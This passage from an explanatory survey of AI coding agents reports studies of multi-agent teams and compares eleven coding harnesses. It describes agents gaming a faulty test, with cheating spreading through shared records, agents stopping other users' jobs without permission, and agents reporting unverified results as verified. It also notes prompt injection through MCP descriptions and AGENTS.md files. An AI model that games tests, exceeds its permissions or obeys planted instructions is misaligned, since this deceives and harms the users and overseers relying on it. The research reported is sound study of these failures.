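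*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) calls this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. The study compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

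No program could do both. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them without a single false alarm would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

So the agents had to choose between missing patients and exceeding the budget. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models.

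Coders in the team tended to stay within their own modules. With Mythos Preview, the team was less likely than a single agent to run the complete program on patient data, to discover that the program missed patients, and to attempt a repair after discovering this. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained less on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, where the gaps were also smaller (3 to 17 points).

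The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and have the manager publish a safety specification before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this brought the team back to the single agent's level with every model. The lead alone worked less consistently, and the specification alone helped only a little. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, and neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety. That last arrangement is close to how Cursor's agents worked when they had equal status.

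The experiment tested only Claude models and used the single agent's choice as the standard. A team that missed more patients but kept costs down was still following one of its two instructions, so the gap between the team and the single agent does not simply measure how often teams write bad code. The Lua interpreter case suggests that problems no agent is responsible for also arise in ordinary programming. There, a team could name one agent to run the combined program and fix faults in any module.

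### Evidence that no agent uses

More agents also means more chances to notice a mistake, but Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems suggests that teams often miss them. In the median run, the mistake that caused the failure occurred 18% of the way through, so teams tend to go wrong early, as single agents do.

Most of the runs contained evidence against the mistake, but agents usually ignored it. In 41 of the 68 runs with such evidence, Wang and colleagues found that no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool raised an alarm in 31% of all the runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the team changed its next action but kept the belief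 that had caused the problem.

The study's largest group is role-playing teams in which a manager recruits agents with named areas of expertise. About a fifth of these runs failed from the start because the manager gave the experts a garbled version of the task or a different one. Forwarding the user's original words along with any summary would be a simple precaution.

Few of the tasks involved programming. A model labelled the runs, and the researchers did not measure how well its labels matched those of human annotators. In the 88 runs where people had already marked a decisive mistake, the model chose a step within one of theirs 59% of the time. The study did not compare teams with single agents, so it can't show whether teams ignore evidence more often than one agent would. It does show that adding an agent to check the work is not enough unless that agent reads the evidence and the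 others have to act on what it finds.

### When each user has a separate agent

Agents that belong to different people may compete, because they don't share a goal as members of a team do. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone, in 77 simulated scenarios. In three of them, four developers each wanted a pull request repaired and merged before a deadline, but the shared test machines couldn't process every request in time.

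With Claude Opus 5, the separate agents merged changes worth 81% of the best possible plan's value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. The separate agents could talk to each other through comments but rarely merged the most important changes first. When the researchers told them the release manager's order of priority, they reached about 97% without a leader. The agents had lacked a shared order of priority, which a team can write down once for everyone's agents.

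The gap was wider when agents working for up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget. With Opus 5, separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible value and a coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents in large groups never acted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents acted in groups of four and 25% in groups of 16, although the groups also had different jobs. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, but Opus 5 agents never did.

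Messages between agents can also arrive too late. In scenarios where people placed a group order or booking, the agent that completed it had almost always been sent another user's special request, but had seen the request in only 47% to 67% of runs. The researchers then reran failed runs with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns met the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

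The researchers designed the scenarios to create conflicts, and the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every user's request. Developers in one company could often share such a coordinator, but people from competing companies would be unlikely to give one agent all their plans.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that can read each other's work can also copy each other's cheating. Vaid tested about 20,000 agents, using six commercial models, on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

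When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid put such agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's code and whether it had passed. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents could copy a working method from the record, but the approval mattered too, because they copied the same cheat less when it was labeled as rejected. Adding a single line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

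Careful review did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one set of teams, a cheating member led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Only 12 cheated after one warning about the faulty test, and 2 after a second. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

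In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But as in most of the experiments, Vaid had planted the first cheater, so these rates don't show how often cheating would start by itself. Honest agents also had no way to pass the faulty test, which made cheating unusually tempting. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

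Starting with a clean context also makes agents less likely to carry cheating over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

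## What coding agents have in common: the source code of eleven systems

Benchmark scores show how well a harness works with a given model, but not how it is built. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, about four million lines in all, for *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents*. They used the versions current in July 2026 and compared seven parts of each: the loop, the connection to models, the tools, context and memory, permissions, helper agents, and the ways users can add features. They had examined eight of the systems in April, so they could also see what had changed in three months.

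| System | Maker | Built-in tools | Isolation from the rest of the computer | Helper agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 43 | Optional | Yes |
| Codex | OpenAI | 25–30 | Built in | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Over 35 | Built in | Yes |
| Mistral Vibe | Mistral | Over 12 | None | Yes |
| OpenHands | OpenHands | Over 25 | Containers or remote machines | Yes |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | 17 | None | Yes |
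| Hermes | Nous Research | 69 | Depends on where it runs | Yes |
| Pi | Mario Zechner | 7 | None | Through an extension |
| Aider | Volunteers | 13 editing formats | None | No |
| Mini-SWE-agent | Princeton and Stanford | 1 | Optional | No |
| OpenClaw | Volunteers | Over 109 | None | Yes |

The researchers didn't run the systems on a common set of tasks, so their study shows what developers chose but not which choices work best. The entry for Claude Code is the least certain, because it is based on a copy of the source code that circulated online in March. The researchers included OpenClaw, a personal assistant that passes coding jobs to other agents, for contrast.

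### What nearly all of them share

All eleven systems run some version of the loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Their developers wrote these loops themselves, and none used a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, a library of ready-made parts for building agents. Barbaste and colleagues think this is because frameworks hide the exact prompts, which makes mistakes harder to trace when an agent is changing real code.

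The agents search for exact words, list files and open the ones that look relevant. None of the systems searches code with embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. Searching for exact words suits code because a function has the same name wherever the program uses it, and an index of embeddings would go out of date with every edit. Aider also gives the model a short map of the functions and classes most relevant to the conversation.

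The study advises developers not to build either of these, but their absence from eleven products doesn't show whether they help. The study itself cites a benchmark in which retrieving extra text helped substantially when a model had to look up how a library works, but hardly at all when the model already had enough information.

The agreement between the systems is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their developers copy each other. Codex lets users attach scripts, called hooks, that can inspect or block an action, and its names for them are almost identical to Claude Code's. In the comments of the code that applies edits, Hermes's developers credit OpenCode, and OpenCode's developers credit Gemini CLI and another agent, Cline. The similarities among the eleven systems may therefore come from a few original decisions.

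### Where they differ

The systems edit files in eight different ways. In Claude Code, the model supplies the old text and the new text, and the edit fails unless the old text occurs exactly once in the file. If a line such as "return total" appears twice, the model has to try again with more of the surrounding code. Hermes tries nine increasingly loose ways of matching the text, which avoids a retry when the model gets the spacing wrong but adds some risk of changing the wrong place. OpenCode gives GPT models an editing tool like the one in Codex and gives other models a different one.

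A large set of tools makes the prompt longer, since the model needs a description of each one. Claude Code initially shows the model only a core set and lets it search for the others, which shortens the first prompt by about 40%.

Seven systems compact a conversation when it reaches a set length, but they differ in that length and in what they keep. Claude Code waits until about 13,000 tokens remain. Gemini CLI starts when the context window is half full and keeps the latest 30% of the conversation word for word. Pi and OpenCode update the previous summary instead of writing a new one, so early decisions are less likely to disappear. Hermes starts a new session linked to the old one, and the agent can still search the original text.

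The systems differ more in what they remember from one session to the next. In Codex, a background agent extracts lessons from recent sessions and organises them without asking the user. Gemini CLI also has an agent propose lessons, but the user must approve them before they take effect. Hermes limits its permanent notes to two files of 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and Pi keeps none. Automatic memory saves the user work, but a false note could mislead the agent in every later session.

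Codex has the most layers of protection. It checks a command against fixed rules and the user's hooks, can ask a second model to review it, and uses the operating system to limit what the command can reach. OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project folder by default. Hermes lets users turn off approvals but still blocks twelve kinds of command, including one that would erase the whole disk. Pi's documentation argues that a partial barrier would be worse than none, because users might mistake it for real protection.

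Some safeguards exist only in the instructions to the model. OpenCode tells the model that an edit will fail if it hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this. Hermes does enforce a similar rule, and its harness makes the agent continue if it has changed code and tries to finish without running a check. This addresses the false reports of success described earlier more directly than an instruction to be honest, although the agent could still run a weak check.

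Nine of the eleven systems can use helper agents, mostly to explore a codebase in parallel rather than to write code. Mistral Vibe allows only a read-only helper, while Claude Code's helpers can start their own helpers. This preference for exploration fits Samway and colleagues' results for teams that delegated only investigation and planning.

### How much harness does a task need?

The main part of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines long, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code. Yet mini-SWE-agent's reported benchmark scores are in the same range as those of far larger systems. Much of the extra code has little to do with finishing tasks. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code, for example, supports its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and its connections to other software.

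Barbaste and colleagues suggest that, for a fixed model and a fixed kind of task, success rises steeply as a developer adds the first few parts to a harness and then levels off. They define the "minimum viable scaffold" as the simplest harness that reaches a chosen success rate. If C(H) is the complexity of harness H, and S(H, T, M) is its success rate on tasks T with model M, the minimum for a target p is

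min C(H), such that S(H, T, M) > p

A strong model might be able to fix 70% of a project's small bugs with only a command line. Reaching 95% might require better tests and a way to resume interrupted runs, and a weaker model might not reach it with any harness. A better model should be able to reach the same target on the same tasks with a simpler harness.

The researchers offer this as an intuition and did not measure it. One difficulty is that complexity isn't a single quantity. In StaminaBench, showing agents detailed error messages took very little code and made a huge difference, while thousands of lines for a desktop interface would have made none. Knowing which parts a task needs is therefore more useful than knowing how many. The definition also leaves out safety, because a success rate doesn't reflect whether the agent deleted somebody's data.

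There is some evidence that agents need only a simple harness for benchmark tasks. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a simple single-agent harness matched or beat the scores that developers publish for their models, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases across four benchmarks. No set of tools was best for every family of models.

### A harness that improves itself

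*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for a better harness. The system began with a harness that offered only a command line, then used records of the agent's runs to change the tools, the memory and other parts. It also changed the middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps and can, for example, stop a run that has become too expensive.

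Barbaste and colleagues report that the new tools raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, the middleware by 2.2 and the long-term memory by 5.6. The new system prompt (the harness's standing instructions) lowered it by 2.3 when used alone. They take this as a sign that tools, middleware and memory carry over to new settings better than written instructions do. The complete harness also helped models from other families, so its benefit wasn't specific to one family.

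The smaller differences are too close to the variation between identical runs to rank the parts with confidence. Memory had the largest effect, but some of the lessons it stored may help only on tasks like those in the benchmark. The result for the prompt doesn't show that instructions are useless. Lyu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to explore the original program first, which helped on hard tasks, perhaps because it corrected a specific habit.

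### Models that depend on one harness

If most harnesses are interchangeable, a team can switch whenever a better one appears, but training can make this harder. Developers often improve open models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on records of successful agent runs. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) note in *DCAS* that the open collections of such records come almost exclusively from OpenHands. Liu and Han cite results from *DCAS* in which models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without this training varied far less.

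*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) explains how this can happen, using tasks on simple web pages. A model's score is the best score the harness makes possible, minus what the model loses by using the harness badly. In one experiment, a new harness let the model send several clicks at once. This raised the best possible score slightly but increased the model's losses by about ten times as much, so its score fell. After training in the new harness, the model did better than it would have with more training in the old one, so a quick trial can make a good harness look bad.

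Developers can reduce this dependence. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of runs that included explicit planning, and it improved in harnesses it had not trained with. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training models in many harnesses at once made them better at following instructions, keeping track of their work and recovering from errors when the harness changed.

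The 29-point loss is the largest reported, and it comes from fine-tuned open models. The leading commercial models may depend much less on their makers' harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better on Liu and Han's hard tasks in Claude Code than in two harnesses from other developers. Still, the best harness can vary with the tasks, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring one changed between collections of tasks for four of five models.

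Model developers have another advantage that doesn't depend on training. OpenAI can send Codex new instructions and tool settings from its servers on the day it releases a model, without users installing anything. Hermes, Pi and OpenCode support many companies' models and offer most of the same features, but their developers have to work out and maintain each model's settings themselves.

### The Model Context Protocol

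Shared standards make it easier to leave a product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. For example, a company that wants its agents to read its bug tracker can run a small program called an MCP server, either on the developer's machine or elsewhere on the network. The harness requests a list of the server's tools, with descriptions, and passes it to the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

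Without a standard, connecting eight agents to 20 services could take 160 separate connectors (8 × 20). With MCP, each agent and each service needs to implement the protocol only once, for a total of 28 implementations (8 + 20).

Eight of the eleven systems support MCP, including all four made by model developers. Barbaste and colleagues cite a count of more than 8,000 MCP servers. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation, so no single AI company now owns it.

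The main practical objection is that every connected tool takes up space in the prompt, whether or not the task needs it. Hermes limits this by replacing the full list with a search tool once the descriptions would fill more than 10% of the context window. A server's description can also contain hidden instructions to the model, so Hermes scans for these. The harness's isolation doesn't cover tools run by an outside server, as Bolin pointed out for Codex.

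Pi deliberately omits MCP support. Its documentation instead recommends ordinary command-line programs with a text file explaining how to use them, since agents can already run commands and read files. This is simpler for a single developer, but MCP is more useful for a company that wants to connect many agents to the same service through one controlled connection with its own login and permissions.

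There is little evidence that either approach makes agents more successful. Liu and Han cite a comparison of MCP and command-line tools on one Git task, in which the same model used 139 times as many tokens in the worst harness as in the best. One task can't settle the question, but the result suggests that how a harness handles tools can matter more than the protocol it uses to reach them.

### AGENTS.md and skills

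AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions, is simpler than MCP. It might list the command that runs the tests and the folders agents should leave alone. OpenAI donated the format to the same foundation in December 2025. At least six of the eleven systems read AGENTS.md, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI have used their own files, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. Some harnesses read several of these files, so a team doesn't always have to maintain a separate copy for each tool.

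Two agents that both read AGENTS.md can still get different instructions from the same repository. Suppose a repository has one AGENTS.md at the top and another in its payments folder, which says that all amounts must be in cents. Codex automatically loads the files from the top of the project down to the folder where the user started it. If the user started it in the top folder, it automatically loads only the general file. OpenCode adds the second file when the agent opens something in the payments folder.

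The file is only advice, so important rules need something to enforce them, such as permissions or the linters OpenAI's team used. The file can also be a security risk, because an agent that opens a stranger's repository may treat the stranger's text as instructions. Hermes refuses to load a file that looks like an attack, while according to Pi's documentation, such attacks can't be prevented.

A newer format, called skills, packages instructions for a particular job, sometimes with scripts. An agent might at first see only the name and a short description of a skill for releasing a new version, then read the rest when it has a release to make. Nine of the eleven systems support skills, one more than support MCP. OpenCode also looks for skills in Claude Code's folder, so a user who switches from Claude Code can keep using the same ones.

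### Products that change quickly

Standards can keep a team's files usable, but they can't stop a vendor from discontinuing the product the team uses. Google launched Antigravity in November 2025 as a code editor and has since turned it into a tool for managing agents, with a command-line version and an SDK (a kit for building its agent into other software). In May 2026 Google announced that the command-line version would replace Gemini CLI, and on 18 June it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers. The replacement is closed source, whereas anyone could inspect and modify Gemini CLI's code.

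Codex has spread from the terminal to desktop and web versions. Its code grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.1 million in three months as OpenAI added features such as memory and a marketplace for extensions. More features make a product more useful, but users who leave then have more to replace.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, in a deal that valued the company at $60 billion, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) ("Cursor renamed Grok Build"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At the start of December, SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, which was already the name of SpaceX's terminal agent. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that Cursor's harness now runs both the editor and the terminal tool.

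Ehsan (2026) notes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that many developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. Grok Build still offers models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November, but has postponed the cutoff without announcing a new date. A team that relies on GPT models in Grok Build could lose them because of a dispute between the two companies, even if both products still work.

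Vendors are also making it easier to switch from their rivals' agents. Codex can import a user's settings and past sessions from Claude Code. Grok Build's terminal version can import Claude Code's settings and continue sessions that began in Claude Code or Codex. However, an imported conversation may work less well with a model that didn't write it.

### Vendor, open or in-house

A harness from a model's developer is usually the easiest to start with. It supports new models immediately, and a company with many developers can manage their settings centrally. But the vendor can change the price, the features or the available models. Such a harness best suits a team that is happy with one company's models and could tolerate a few weeks of disruption if it had to switch.

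An open harness lets a team inspect the code, change it and switch models. If later changes make the project worse, anyone can continue from an earlier version, as Alibaba did when it built Qwen Code from Gemini CLI. But an open licence doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep working on the project. Aider helped to establish this kind of tool, but volunteers now maintain it and made only 18 changes between April and July. If a project's maintainers don't keep up with each new model's requirements, the team using the harness has to.

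Building a harness in-house gives a team the most control, and the first version can be small. Barbaste and colleagues print one of about 90 lines, with four tools, project instructions and compaction. They suspect it would match mini-SWE-agent's scores but haven't tested this. Their harness has no isolation, no approval step and no way to resume after a crash, and adding these would take most of the work. Building in-house makes most sense for an unusual job, such as one that must run on a closed network or needs a particular person's approval before every change to production.

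Developers can also combine these options. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, but they also let developers build the companies' own harnesses into other programs. This saves work but makes the developers dependent on a vendor again. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside its own system. Databricks' Omnigent also lets a user switch between harnesses in the middle of a session, but somebody has to maintain its roughly one million lines of code.

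Whichever option a team chooses, it can keep its tests, instructions and skills in its own repository and occasionally run a few real tasks in a second harness. This takes little effort and would show the team how hard switching is before a vendor's decision forces it to switch.
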